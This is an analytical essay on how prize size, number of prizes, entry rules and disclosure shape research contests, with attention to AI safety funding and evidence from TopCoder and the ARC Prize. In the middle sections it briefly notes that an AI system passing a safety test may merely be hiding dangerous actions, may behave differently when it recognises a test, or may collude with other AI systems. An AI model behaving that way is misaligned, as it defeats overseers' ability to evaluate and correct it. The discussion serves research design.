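Replacing one large prize with several small ones reduced the average novelty and overall creativity of the ideas, and even the best submissions were less novel. Participants competing for small prizes also spent less time developing their ideas and wrote shorter submissions, which suggests that a single prize may produce novelty because people work harder for it. Graff Zivin and Lyons, whose experiment in Baja California also found less novelty with several prizes, could not test this explanation because they recorded who registered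 and submitted but not how long anyone worked.

If a single large prize makes people more original because they work harder, a funder might get as much novelty from several large prizes, at a higher cost but without encouraging gambles. If it makes them more original because they gamble, increasing the size of several prizes would not help, because doubling every prize leaves risk-taking unchanged in the model of Fang and colleagues. The survey experiment does not show which explanation is right, because dividing a fixed sum into more prizes also makes each one smaller.

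The number of prizes made no difference to participation in the group as a whole, although women and older people submitted more ideas when there were several. The choice of judges mattered more. Participants submitted more ideas when they expected people with the same job, rather than managers, to judge them. The best ideas were also more novel and more creative overall when people with the same job were the judges, while ideas were more useful on average when managers were. *How can contests motivate creativity*, a summary of the same study, attributes the greater usefulness to participants believing that managers care about feasibility and the cost of implementation. It adds that the effect of the judges did not depend significantly on the number of prizes, so an organiser can decide on each separately.

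Announcing a judging panel of working researchers might therefore encourage unconventional safety proposals without changing the prize money. However, ideas for surveys are very different from research, and the experiment showed what participants submit when peers judge them, not whether peers notice errors.

In a 2015 laboratory experiment by Brüggemann and Meub, participants created products, could build on one another's earlier products, and set the royalty that others would pay to do so. One contest rewarded the best single innovation and another rewarded a participant's innovations in total. Neither increased innovation overall compared with having no contest, and both made participants less willing to cooperate. When progress depends on using other people's work, changing what the prize rewards may not be enough to offset the damage from rivalry.

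### The case for one large prize in safety research

Even if a single prize makes entrants more original, a funder needs a reason to accept more failures in exchange for originality. In safety research, the argument for doing so depends on four premises: that most of the value of research comes from a few results, that the approaches researchers already know may be inadequate, that a funder can easily discard failures, and that judges can recognise a success. If all four are true, the funder should encourage long shots and pay for the best outcome.

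**A few results account for most of the value.** The essay *Science is a strong-link problem* classes science as a problem where the best items decide the outcome, unlike weak-link problems such as food safety, where the worst items do. If researchers eventually abandon bad theories for better ones, a bad theory does limited harm and an exceptional one is worth a great deal. The history of AI safety fits this to some extent. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026 and finds that a few merged into the mainstream while others faded.

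But a direction can survive for reasons other than its value. The same history finds that funding and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years, so some directions may have faded because funding came too late. Differences in value across two decades of a field are also weak evidence about the value of thirty entries to one contest that all address the same question.

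A more serious problem is that people act on research before scientists have finished checking it. Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking a vaccine to autism did great damage, and the many sound papers on vaccines did not prevent it. Understanding how AI systems work may be a strong-link problem, but deciding whether to release one is more like food safety. The premise is therefore more plausible for contests that seek ideas than for contests whose winners a developer will rely on immediately.

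**Known approaches may be inadequate.** Developers hope to combine several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses, but this works only if the safeguards fail in different circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far seven alignment techniques share seven possible causes of failure. The techniques include interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and debate between AI systems. They might fail because AI systems collude with one another, for example, or because developers are unwilling to pay the extra cost of safety.

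Suppose a developer has three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All three fail at once in 0.1% of cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always fail together. In the second situation, halving the failure rate of all three would reduce the joint failure rate to 5%. Adding a fourth safeguard that fails half the time, independently of the others, would have the same effect. A contest that rewarded each entry only for its own failure rate would rank this fourth safeguard last.

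This is a good reason to want novel methods, provided they don't share the weaknesses of existing ones. A method can look unlike anything in the literature and still have a familiar weakness, such as working only when the model doesn't recognise a test. The funder would do better to score entries on whether they catch failures that other safeguards miss than to offer a single prize and hope for originality.

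Promising new approaches may also be scarce. According to Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a central challenge for the company's alignment researchers is identifying concrete technical work that can be done today. They expect AI development to have radically transformed the world by the time catastrophic risks are substantial, so today's researchers have to guess which problems will still matter. When good long shots are hard to find, a winner-take-all prize may push entrants towards bad ones.

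**The organiser of a contest like ARC's loses little when entries fail, but the field loses more.** If 20 teams of two people each work for three months and one team wins, the other 19 have spent nine and a half person-years. Some of that time will have produced skills or publishable results. They could have spent the rest on other safety work, and the funder may not notice the loss because it never paid for the hours. Evidence from Hofstetter and colleagues also suggests that many of the losers will not enter the next contest.

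The funder also can't discard failures it doesn't recognise. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why apparent success in safety research can mislead, including the "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who long denied using banned drugs. When a system passes a safety test, researchers may have made it safe or just good at hiding its dangerous actions. An entry that made a system good at hiding them would earn a high score, and a winner-take-all contest might give it the entire prize.

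**Judges can recognise a success.** How far this holds depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three kinds. In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a clear quantitative measure improved. In "normal science", where he includes mathematics, researchers have established ways to check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or formal methods to settle whether an argument is right.

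ARC's estimation contest, or at least its leaderboard, belongs to the first kind, and a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture belongs to the second. For both, one large prize for the best result is a reasonable way to encourage long shots if the measure captures what the funder wants. But much of the hope for an entirely new approach to safety lies in conceptual research. Judges of a new argument about how an AI system would behave without human oversight have no scores to compare or proof to check, so a single large prize would stake the whole budget on their opinion.

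## Effort and entry: who takes part and how hard they work

Judges can choose only among the entries they receive, so an organiser must also consider who enters and how much work they do. The number of entrants, the effort each makes and the quality of the best entry can move in different directions. If a rule change turns a contest with ten teams working 400 hours each into one with thirty teams working 200 hours each, total effort rises from 4,000 hours to 6,000 while effort per team halves. The best entry might get better or worse, depending on whether the problem is better suited to long work by one team or to many separate attempts.

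### Why models disagree about the number of prizes

In 1902 Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and proposed a ratio of 3 to 1. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, call his answer somewhat arbitrary because he never stated the organiser's goal. In their model, the organiser wants to maximise total effort. Entrants differ in ability, and only they know their own. More able entrants find effort easier. Luck plays no part, so whoever makes the most effort wins.

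A larger first prize makes everyone work harder, especially the most able entrants. Adding a second prize makes the most able work less, because they lose less by missing first place, but it makes entrants of middling or low ability work harder. If the cost of effort is linear or concave, the effort lost from the most able always outweighs the effort gained from the others, so a single prize is best. If the cost is convex, meaning each further unit of effort is harder than the last, several prizes may be better.

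For example, suppose that with linear costs, a single prize would lead two entrants to make efforts of 9 and 1, and two prizes would lead them to make efforts of 6 and 3. The single prize gives the higher total, 10 against 9. If the cost rises with the square of effort, each entrant's effort in this model is the square root of what it would have been, so two prizes give the higher total, about 4.18 against 4. Convex costs are plausible for researchers near a deadline, when each extra hour is harder to find.

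*Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) assumes that entrants are equally able and have convex effort costs. Under these assumptions, making prizes more unequal or adding entrants always reduces effort. Kim and colleagues reproduce the argument about unequal prizes. Equal rivals compete until nobody expects a profit, so the average cost of an entrant's effort equals the average prize, however the prizes are divided. Unequal prizes make effort more variable, which raises its average cost when costs are convex, so average effort has to fall. If the cost is the square of effort, a steady effort of 1 costs 1, but choosing 0 or 2 with equal probability costs 2 on average. To bring the average cost back to 1, the entrant must choose 0 or 1.41 with equal probability, which averages 0.71.

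*The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2024) connects the two models by letting ability take a limited number of values. When entrants are equally able and costs are linear, the division of the prize money doesn't affect average effort. Once entrants are even slightly uncertain about one another's ability, a single prize is strictly best for linear or concave costs. The effect of moving money between lower prizes depends on who enters. With linear costs and two levels of ability, moving money from a low prize to a middle one reduces effort if most entrants are at the lower level. This may describe a safety contest with a few specialists and many beginners, in which case the organiser would have little reason to make the second prize much larger than the fifth.

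The best way to divide the prize money also depends on the kind of luck involved. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) studies equally able entrants whose results are the sum of effort and luck, and for whom each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. In equilibrium they all make the same effort, so luck alone decides the ranking. A little more effort helps an entrant only if it moves them up the ranking, which is more likely when the gap to the next entrant is small. With light-tailed luck, where extreme values are rare, the gaps grow slowly towards the top, if at all, and a single prize produces the most effort. With heavy-tailed luck, the leader is often so far ahead that a little more effort from anyone else would not have changed who won, and sharing the prize money produces more effort.

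The difference can be large. For ten entrants, their formula allows a comparison between a single prize and nine equal prizes with the same total value:

- If luck is equally likely to take any value within a fixed range, the single prize makes a little extra effort nine times as rewarding.
- If luck follows an exponential distribution, the two schedules reward extra effort equally.
- If the chance that luck exceeds a value x falls in proportion to 1/x³, the nine prizes make extra effort about 1.8 times as rewarding.

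Entrants in that model cannot choose how much luck affects their results, whereas a research team can often choose a riskier or safer project. Kim and colleagues let entrants freely add any amount of unbiased randomness to their results. With convex costs, each entrant then chooses a single level of effort, x, and randomises the result. That level satisfies x·c′(x) = 1/n, where n is the number of entrants, c′(x) is the marginal cost of effort and the total prize money is 1. The prize schedule does not appear in the equation. Winner-take-all maximises effort in this case, but so does every other schedule that pays nothing for last place.

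In the earlier example of ten entrants whose costs rise with the square of their score, a single prize produced about 42% less effort than nine equal prizes. That gap disappears once entrants can gamble, because the single prize then produces more effort than before and the equal prizes produce less.

| Assumptions | Schedule with the most effort | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities differ and are private, costs linear or concave | One prize | Moldovanu and Sela |
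| Abilities differ and are private, costs convex | One or several prizes | Moldovanu and Sela |
| Equal entrants, convex costs, no luck | Equal prizes for all but the last | *Turning Up the Heat* |
| Equal entrants, convex costs, light-tailed luck | One prize | Drugov and Ryvkin |
| Equal entrants, convex costs, power-law luck | Equal prizes for all but the last | Drugov and Ryvkin |
| Equal entrants, convex costs, freely chosen risk | All schedules tie | Kim and colleagues |
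| Equal entrants, concave costs, freely chosen risk | One prize | Kim and colleagues |

The tie seems the most useful guide for research contests, since their entrants choose both how hard to work and what to attempt. It also fits the Copenhagen experiment by Andersson and colleagues, in which only the flattest schedule reduced effort. An organiser could therefore worry less about average effort and choose the schedule for its effects on risk, novelty and repeat entry.

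In contests with very many entrants, risk aversion and convex effort costs are both reasons to offer many prizes, according to *Effort-Maximizing Contests*. If costs are convex and the marginal cost of effort starts near zero, the best prize schedule pays nearly everyone.

### Who decides to enter

In most of these models everyone takes part, but real researchers compare the contest with other uses of their time. Suppose a newcomer has a 2% chance of coming first and a 40% chance of reaching the top ten, while a favourite has chances of 30% and 95%. The contest takes a month, which the newcomer values at $2,000 and the favourite at $15,000.

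| Division of $80,000 | Newcomer expects | Favourite expects | Who enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prize | $1,600 | $24,000 | Favourite |
| Ten prizes of $8,000 | $3,200 | $7,600 | Newcomer |
| $53,000, then nine prizes of $3,000 | $2,200 | $17,850 | Both |

Offering several prizes draws in people who doubt they can win, but making the prizes equal can drive away the people most likely to win. A large first prize with several small ones may attract both groups.

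The evidence that the number of prizes affects participation is mixed. In the Baja California contest, the number of prizes made little difference to entry, but in the study by Hofstetter and colleagues it affected who came back. Organizers of repeat AI safety contests have reason to care about this, since the AI Alignment Prize, an early example, drew fewer entries as its rounds went on.

People who choose to enter a contest may also work harder than people assigned to compete. A field experiment in an algorithm contest, *High Incentives, Sorting on Skills -- Or just a Taste for Competition?*, found that workers who choose the setting they prefer may work twice as hard or more. A funder could therefore gain by offering both a contest and grants and letting researchers choose, because a good researcher who dislikes competition may do poor work in a contest or stay away.

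If all entrants are equally likely to win, doubling their number halves each person's expected prize. The best evidence on whether people respond by working less comes from a programming platform.

### Adding rivals on TopCoder

TopCoder holds regular contests in which programmers have 75 minutes to solve three problems. Software scores each solution for correctness and speed. A contest typically attracts several hundred people, and TopCoder divides them into rooms of up to 20. Every room gets the same problems, but entrants compete mainly within their own room, where their rank determines any cash prize. Some rooms are smaller because the total rarely divides evenly by 20 and because some people don't show up.

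In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) used this near-random variation to compare rooms working on the same problem. Their data cover 645 problems from 2001 to 2007 and 9,661 combinations of room and problem, all from the platform's upper division. They controlled for the skill ratings of the people in each room. The average score was 283 points, and nearly all rooms had 15 to 20 people.

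They also separated problems by uncertainty. TopCoder's designers label each problem with one or more of 16 fields of knowledge, such as geometry or sorting. Problems from a single field usually have a standard solution method. In one, entrants had to calculate how many playing cards could form a bridge over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Problems that combine fields often have no standard method. One problem about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it produced a working solution.

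The table shows the estimated change in points for each additional rival.

| Problems | Average score | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One field of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Across all problems, an extra rival reduced the average score by about 1.6% and had no clear effect on the best score. Boudreau and colleagues explain that rivals weaken each person's incentive to work but also add independent attempts, which raise the chance that somebody finds an exceptional solution. On routine problems the weaker incentive has the larger effect, so five more rivals would lower the best score by about 27 points. On uncertain problems the extra attempts roughly offset the weaker incentive or slightly outweigh it.

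The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant. The 2.2-point gain is less certain, because the published standard errors suggest the true effect could be zero. The study therefore gives a good reason to limit the number of entrants when the method is known, but a weaker reason to increase it when the method is unknown. Much safety research is closer to the basketball problem.

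These contests also differ from research. Everyone had the same 75 minutes, so nobody could respond to extra rivals by working fewer hours, and entrants had registered before they knew the size of their room. The results show how rivalry affects concentration among people already taking part, but they offer little evidence about whether a researcher would give up three months to compete against 15 teams or 1,500.

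### Why the best entrants respond differently

Adding competitors can improve some people's performance and worsen others', which an average can hide. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, examined 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes, in which 2,775 people took part between 2005 and 2007. Increasing a room from 17 people to 19 had no detectable effect on the scores of the least skilled, lowered the scores of people in the middle, and raised the scores of roughly the top 5%.

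Moldovanu and Sela's model predicts this pattern. The least skilled were unlikely to win anyway. People in the middle already face many close rivals, and one more makes further effort hard to justify. The most skilled expect winnings worth more than their effort, so they can work harder to stay ahead. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* reaches a similar conclusion, correcting an earlier theory in which every solver works less as the field grows.

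More recent evidence also suggests that the effect of competition depends on skill. *When Rivalry Backfires* (2025) uses records of 16,846 programmers and more than 4.6 million competitive encounters. Programmers placed by chance among opponents they had a history of rivalry with performed better on average, but less skilled programmers performed worse.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti also simulated other designs. In their simulations, enlarging a room from 14 people to 25 with fixed prizes lowers the average score by 41 points and raises the maximum by 386. If the prize money grows with the room, the average rises by 113 points instead. The 386-point gain looks too high. It amounts to 35 points per added person, whereas the 2011 study found no gain when it compared rooms directly.

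Another simulation divided entrants into groups by skill. People near the top of each group did better because they now had a real chance of a prize, while people near the bottom did worse because they no longer had weaker entrants close behind them. Organisers often defend such divisions by arguing that unequal ability discourages effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, conclude that this claim has no robust basis in theory for one-off contests, since in common models unequal ability can raise total effort as well as lower it. A beginners' division is easier to justify as a way to keep new people involved.

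### Shortlists and the size of the prize

An organiser who wants fewer but harder-working entrants can publish a shortlist before the main work begins. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) models an organiser who ranks registrants by ability, using past results or CVs, and admits only the best. To get the greatest effort from any one person, the organiser should admit two people and offer one prize. Each additional finalist lowers the others' chances of winning, which reduces the effort behind the best entry.

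To get the greatest total effort when each extra unit of effort is as burdensome to a contestant as the last, the organiser should admit a larger group of finalists and pay equal prizes to all but one of them. The best number of finalists depends on how ability varies, but in a large field it never exceeds about 32% of registrants. With 1,000 registrants, that is at most about 316 finalists and 315 prizes.

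The advice to admit only two finalists assumes that effort alone determines quality, so a third finalist cannot succeed by trying something the other two overlooked. The TopCoder results suggest that this simplification is reasonable for routine problems but harmful for uncertain ones. The organiser must also be able to recognise ability, which is harder in a young field where many promising people have no track record. A safety funder might do better to shortlist ten or twenty brief proposals than two famous names.

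Prize size also affects how long entrants keep trying. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) describes entrants who make repeated attempts, each with a random result, until one is good enough to submit. If there is no limit on attempts, entrants stop at the first result in the top fraction Nc/W of possible results, where N is the number of entrants, c is the cost of an attempt and W is the prize.

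With ten entrants, a $50,000 prize and attempts that cost $500, each entrant holds out for a result in the top tenth. This takes ten attempts on average, so together they spend $50,000, the value of the prize. Doubling the prize doubles the number of attempts, because entrants then hold out for a result in the top twentieth. If the number of entrants doubles instead, each makes half as many attempts and the total stays the same.

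Dividing the prize money differently has no effect in this model unless last place receives some of it. Ozdenoren and Erkurt also find that a larger prize is worth paying when very good results are less rare. Raising the value of every possible result by the same amount makes no difference, because further searching cannot increase that amount.

### When an entry costs almost nothing

The same model is a starting point for thinking about AI tools that make attempts cheaper. If the cost of an attempt falls from $500 to $5, the ten entrants still spend $50,000 between them but make 10,000 attempts instead of 100. Each submits only a result in the top thousandth, so the organiser receives ten much better entries for the same prize.

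This good result depends on entrants knowing how good their attempts are. A team that can check its program against a public test can generate a thousand versions and keep the best. Someone who asks a language model for a thousand arguments about AI oversight may be unable to tell which are sound. They will then submit whatever looks convincing, and the judges will have to search for the sound arguments themselves.

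Cheap attempts also make it worthwhile for more people to enter. At $500 an attempt, a $50,000 prize can cover the costs of at most 100 entrants making one attempt each. At $5, it can cover 10,000. Judging that many entries at half an hour each would take a specialist 5,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work, and could easily cost more than the prize. The 2025 ARC Prize could accept thousands of submissions because software scored them.

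AI also makes a careful write-up weaker evidence that the entrant took the work seriously, because producing one no longer takes weeks. If 45 of 50 serious entrants submit polished work and 5 of 50 casual ones do, a polished entry has a 90% chance of coming from a serious entrant. If AI then makes every entry polished and brings in another 400 casual entrants, the chance falls to 10%. These numbers are hypothetical, and the TopCoder data can't provide real ones because they come from 2007 and earlier.

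Allowing one entry per team makes each team choose among its own attempts before submitting. This does not disadvantage newcomers, and teams can still explore many ideas in private. Organizers need some way to check identities, since one person could otherwise register fifty teams. The limit also does not help when the problem is too many separate entrants.

**Deposits.** An organiser could charge a small deposit and refund it to everyone whose entry meets a basic standard. Suppose a casual entry costs $1 to produce, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $50,000 and has a 10% chance of meeting the standard. Its author gains $4 on average without a deposit, but loses $0.50 on average with a $5 deposit. A serious newcomer with a 50% chance of meeting the standard would forfeit $2.50 on average, which is unlikely to matter.

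The deposit has to be larger if casual entrants are overconfident. Someone who believes they have a 1 in 100 chance of winning would enter unless the deposit exceeded about $550. At that level the same newcomer expects to lose $275 and must have $550 to spare, so the deposit starts to select people by wealth. An organizer who charges for entry also still has to decide how to divide the prizes. Moldovanu and Sela show by example that, with convex costs, several prizes can still be best after a fee has excluded the least able.

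TopCoder uses points instead of money for a similar purpose. After the programming phase, entrants can challenge a rival's solution by submitting a test they expect it to fail. A successful challenge earns 50 points and an unsuccessful one loses 25, so a challenge is worth making only if the entrant thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of success. A research contest could apply the same rule to reports of errors in other teams' work, which would discourage careless reports without asking anyone for money.

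**Reputation requirements.** A contest could accept entries only from people with a publication, a past result or a recommendation. This removes many poor entries with little effort from the organiser, but it mostly disadvantages newcomers, some of whom may have the best ideas. Boudreau and colleagues cite research on the problem-solving platform InnoCentive, where solvers were more likely to succeed on problems further from their own field. They also mention the 1418 contest to design the dome of Florence's cathedral, which was won by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker.

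TopCoder's own solution is less exclusive. Anyone can join, but newcomers start in a lower division and move up once their results earn a high enough rating. A safety contest with an automatic test could do the same by opening its first round to everyone and having human judges review only the entries that pass. Conceptual work has no such test, so the organiser might instead set aside some shortlist places for people without a record and choose among them by a short proposal or by lot.

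## Duplication: when entrants pursue the same approach

Duplication occurs when several teams pursue the same approach and so succeed or fail together. A contest with twenty teams then offers far fewer than twenty separate chances of success. Duplication differs from replication, in which a researcher repeats finished work to check the result, and replication is valuable in its own right.

A second team using the same approach can succeed where the first failed only if the approach is workable. Suppose the approach is workable with probability s, and if it is, each team succeeds with probability e, independently of the others. One team then succeeds with probability se, and at least one of n teams succeeds with probability s(1 − (1 − e)ⁿ). If s is 0.6 and e is 0.5, one team has a 30% chance and ten teams have almost a 60% chance. Adding more teams cannot raise the chance above 60%, because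 there is a 40% chance that the approach is unworkable. Ten fully independent attempts with a 30% chance each would have a 97% chance of producing at least one success.

### Two approaches and one prize

Entrants may choose the same approach even when they know this. Suppose approach A works with probability 0.30 and approach B with probability 0.15, independently of A. If an approach works, everyone who uses it succeeds. Two entrants compete for one prize, and a random draw decides the winner if both succeed.

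| Choices | Each entrant's chance of the prize | Chance of any success |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 15% each | 30% |
| One chooses A, the other B | 27.75% for A, 12.75% for B | 40.5% |
| Both choose B | 7.5% each | 15% |

The entrant on B wins outright if B works and A does not, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.105. They also win half of the 4.5% of cases in which both approaches work. Their total chance of winning, 12.75%, is less than the 15% they would get by staying on A, so both entrants choose A. An entrant who moved to B would lose 2.25 percentage points, but the rival would gain 12.75 and the funder's chance of a solution would rise by 10.5. A larger prize does not help, because it raises the value of both choices in the same proportion.

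Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argue in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that competing firms choose projects that are too alike. A firm that chooses an unusual project benefits society most when its rivals fail, but it does not take all of that benefit into account.

A second attempt at A can be worthwhile if teams often fail at an approach that could have worked. Let e be the chance that a team succeeds at A, given that A can work. The chance that at least one of two teams on A succeeds is then 0.30(2 − e), which exceeds the 40.5% from splitting when e is below 0.65. A funder should therefore worry more about duplication when the main doubt is whether an idea is right than when it is whether anyone can carry it out.

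Adding entrants also eventually leads some of them to try other approaches. With three entrants on A, each has a 10% chance of winning the prize, but one who switches to B has a 12% chance. In general, the first entrant leaves A when the number of entrants exceeds the odds that A works divided by the odds that B works, which here is (0.30/0.70) ÷ (0.15/0.85), or about 2.4. For an approach with only a 1% chance of working, the ratio is about 42, so nobody would try it until the contest had 43 entrants, even though the second to forty-second entrants on A would add nothing. Letina's *The Road Not Taken* (2016) models firms that choose among many research projects and similarly finds that more competitors bring both more variety and more duplication.

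All of this assumes that entrants agree on how likely each approach is to succeed. Researchers often disagree about this, which leads them to pursue different approaches without any help from the organiser.

### Reserving money for an approach

A funder who knows about both approaches can reserve part of the prize for each, and keep either part if its approach fails. If a share r is reserved for B and both entrants pursue A, each expects to win 0.15(1 − r) of the total prize. An entrant who moves to B expects 0.15r, which is more when r exceeds one half.

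The share can also be too large. The entrant who remains on A expects 0.30(1 − r), and would expect 0.075r by joining the other entrant on B. If r exceeds 80%, both choose B and the chance of success falls to 15%.

With $100,000 in total and 60% reserved for B, the entrant on A expects $12,000 and the entrant on B expects $9,000. Each would have expected $15,000 from an open prize. The funder pays $21,000 on average instead of $30,000, but fewer people may want to enter. Raising the total to about $143,000 would bring the average payment back to $30,000.

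Entrants also need to know what their rivals are doing. If the two choose at the same time without communicating, each picks A with probability 5/7 in the symmetric equilibrium. They then choose different approaches only 41% of the time, and the chance of success is 33% rather than 40.5%. An organiser could recover much of the difference with little effort by asking entrants to declare an approach when they register and showing the declarations to later entrants.

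The funder needs a fair idea of the approaches' relative odds of success. If B's true chance is 5%, two entrants will not choose different approaches unless B's share of the prize money exceeds 75%, so reserving 60% for B has no effect. Judges have to recognise which approach an entry uses, since entrants have a reason to describe a variation on A as B. The funder also cannot reserve money by name for an approach nobody has thought of.

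A broader prize category avoids the last problem. In 2025 the ARC Prize paid $25,000 to the team with the best score on its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and $50,000 to the best paper. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning paper, which presented a very small network that scored 8%, against 24% for the leading entry. The third-placed paper's system scored 4% and used no data beyond the puzzle it was solving. Prizes based only on scores would have given either team little or nothing. The paper prize rewards unusual approaches in general, but a panel has to decide which ones deserve the money.

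### Paying more for a clear lead

Letina and Schmutzler (2019), in *Inducing Variety*, look for contest rules that lead entrants to try different approaches when the best one is unknown. We can picture the possible approaches as points on a line, with the prize going to whichever of two entrants is closer to the best one. An entrant who moves towards the rival becomes closer to more of the points where the best approach could be, so both end up in the middle with the same approach.

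Their solution for two entrants is a "bonus tournament", in which each can ask for either a low price or a high one. The buyer accepts the high price only from an entrant whose result is much better than the other's. An entrant who is far ahead therefore earns more than one who is barely ahead, and entrants are likely to get far ahead only by trying something different.

The same idea works in the two-approach example without anyone having to label the entries. Suppose the funder pays each entrant a fraction f of the prize when both succeed. An entrant who stays on A can expect 0.30f of the prize on average, while one who moves to B can expect 0.105 + 0.045f. An entrant therefore does better by moving if f is below about 0.41. With a $100,000 prize, the funder could pay two successful entrants $40,000 each instead of $50,000 and keep the remaining $20,000. The entrants would then choose different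 approaches.

This rule has a drawback in research, where agreement between two teams makes a result more credible. Teams earn less when they agree, and each has an extra reason to hope the other fails, so they will be less willing to share tools. The rule seems better suited to contests in which a program can confirm a success by itself.

### Crowding without shared failures

Too many entrants can also choose the same kind of gamble, even if their results are independent. Suzuki's *Competitive Problem Solving and the Optimal Prize Schemes* (2010) models two entrants racing to solve a problem. Each can use a safe method or a risky one. Only the entrant knows how long their safe method would take, while the risky one may be very quick or very slow. Suzuki's example is the Human Genome Project. The US National Institutes of Health used an established sequencing method, and the company Celera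 used a new one.

An entrant who would be slow with the safe method expects to lose the race with it, and so gambles on the risky one. On problems where the risky method is unlikely to finish early, a winner-take-all prize leads too many entrants of middling speed to gamble. The funder then loses the safe method as a fallback. Suppose the safe method takes 10 months, while the risky one takes 2 months with probability 0.2 and 30 months otherwise. If one entrant uses each method, the first solution arrives after 8.4 months on average. If both use the risky method and their outcomes are independent, the average is about 20 months.

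Suzuki shows that a second prize of the right size, always less than half the money, corrects this because a safe but slower solution then earns something. The organiser can also correct it by announcing that the contest will be winner-take-all only with some probability, and that otherwise each entrant will receive half the money on finishing. When the risky method is likely to be quick, winner-take-all works well and the funder wants both entrants to gamble. The funder therefore has to judge how hard the problem is before choosing the prizes.

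Another kind of duplication occurs when several people find the same thing, such as a flaw in a piece of software. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models people who are invited to search for an object and decide whether to take part, each knowing their own cost of searching. Searchers succeed independently, and if several succeed, one is chosen at random to receive the prize. The risk of losing that draw discourages people from searching, so inviting more of them can lower the chance that anyone finds the object.

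Suppose, for example, that anyone who searches is certain to succeed, the prize is $100,000, and each person's cost of searching is equally likely to be anything from $40,000 to $100,000. If the organiser invites one person, that person always searches. If the organiser invites two, each searches only when their cost is below about $72,700, which happens 55% of the time. Nobody searches in 21% of cases, so inviting the second person cuts the chance of success from 100% to 79%.

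Gersbach and colleagues also find that even an unlimited number of entrants does not guarantee success, unless some people can search at no cost or enjoy searching. In their model, a single prize gives the highest chance of success, but not always the best value for the funder after counting the payout. A safety funder who wants a specialist to spend months looking for one particular flaw may do better to invite a few people than to hold an open call. The case for an open call is stronger when search costs are low or when people are likely to find different flaws.

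### How often ideas repeat

Evidence from lists of ideas suggests that exact repetition is less common than these models might imply. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, analysed 1,368 ideas in five collections from people working in parallel and found only a little repetition. They estimated from the rate of overlap that an unlimited number of similar people would produce about a thousand distinct ideas in the narrowest domain and more than two thousand in the broader ones.

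If twenty entrants each drew one idea from a pool of a thousand equally likely ones, the chance that at least two would draw the same idea would be about 17%. Real entrants concentrate on the more obvious ideas, so the real chance would be higher. Kornish and Ulrich also found that ideas resembling many others tended to be more valuable, and that the least similar ideas were not generally the best. Entrants may choose the same approach because it is good, so an organiser who rewarded difference for its own sake could pay for worse ideas.

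These collections contained ideas for products and businesses, not attempts at one technical problem, and counting distinct ideas does not show whether those ideas share a weakness.

### Sharing work before the deadline

Requiring entrants to publish their work during the contest saves them from repeating one another's steps, but also shows everyone which approach is ahead.

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, studied 733 people working on a computational biology problem. Some worked in groups where everyone could see and reuse intermediate solutions, while others kept their solutions secret until the end. With open disclosure, fewer people took part and they put in less effort, but they performed better on average because they concentrated on the approaches that were already doing well. People working in secret tried a wider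 range of technical approaches.

Disclosure therefore saves some entrants from rebuilding the same tool but leads more of them to depend on the same idea. That is a good tradeoff when a promising method needs improvement, but not when every known method may be wrong.

In 2026, the ARC Prize offered teams money to publish their solutions before the final deadline in November. Its ARC-AGI-3 track tests AI agents on unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The rules required all entrants to publish their code before receiving official scores on the private games, and milestone prizes moved some of that disclosure to the middle of the contest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists prizes of $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500 at the end of June, and the same again at the end of September, for the leading teams that had published their solutions by then.

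A leading team had to weigh this money against the help that disclosure would give its rivals. The first prize for the final ranking was $40,000, so $25,000 in June would make up for a drop of up to 62 percentage points in the team's chance of winning it. But the contest also offered $700,000 for a perfect score, and a drop of less than 4 points in the chance of winning that prize would cancel out the $25,000. Teams that do not expect to win the largest prize are therefore more likely to disclose their work for a milestone prize.

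ARC Prize said it wanted the milestones to inspire new ideas. The three winners in June used two approaches. The research group Tufa Labs came first with "the Duck", a program in which a language model writes and runs Python code to explore each game. The second and third entries, both built from the same official template, showed pictures of the game to a model called Gemma-4-31B and asked it for the next moves. The third team had added machinery for proposing and comparing several moves, but its best run didn't use it. In the announcement, ARC Prize then told newcomers that the fastest way to start was to copy a template or one of the winning entries.

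*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) reports that all three milestone winners had built on the Duck by September. The number of approaches among the prize winners had fallen from two to one. Winners are a small, selective sample, and other teams may have been trying very different things, but Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment would predict a change in this direction.

Teams that copy an approach also copy its faults. The Duck's designers intended the model to see its own earlier reasoning on each turn. Lencevicius mentions a competitor who audited the published code and reported that it never passed this reasoning on. If that is correct, every team that copied the code unchanged had the same fault. Another competitor added layers one at a time to a program based on the Duck and found that almost none improved its score.

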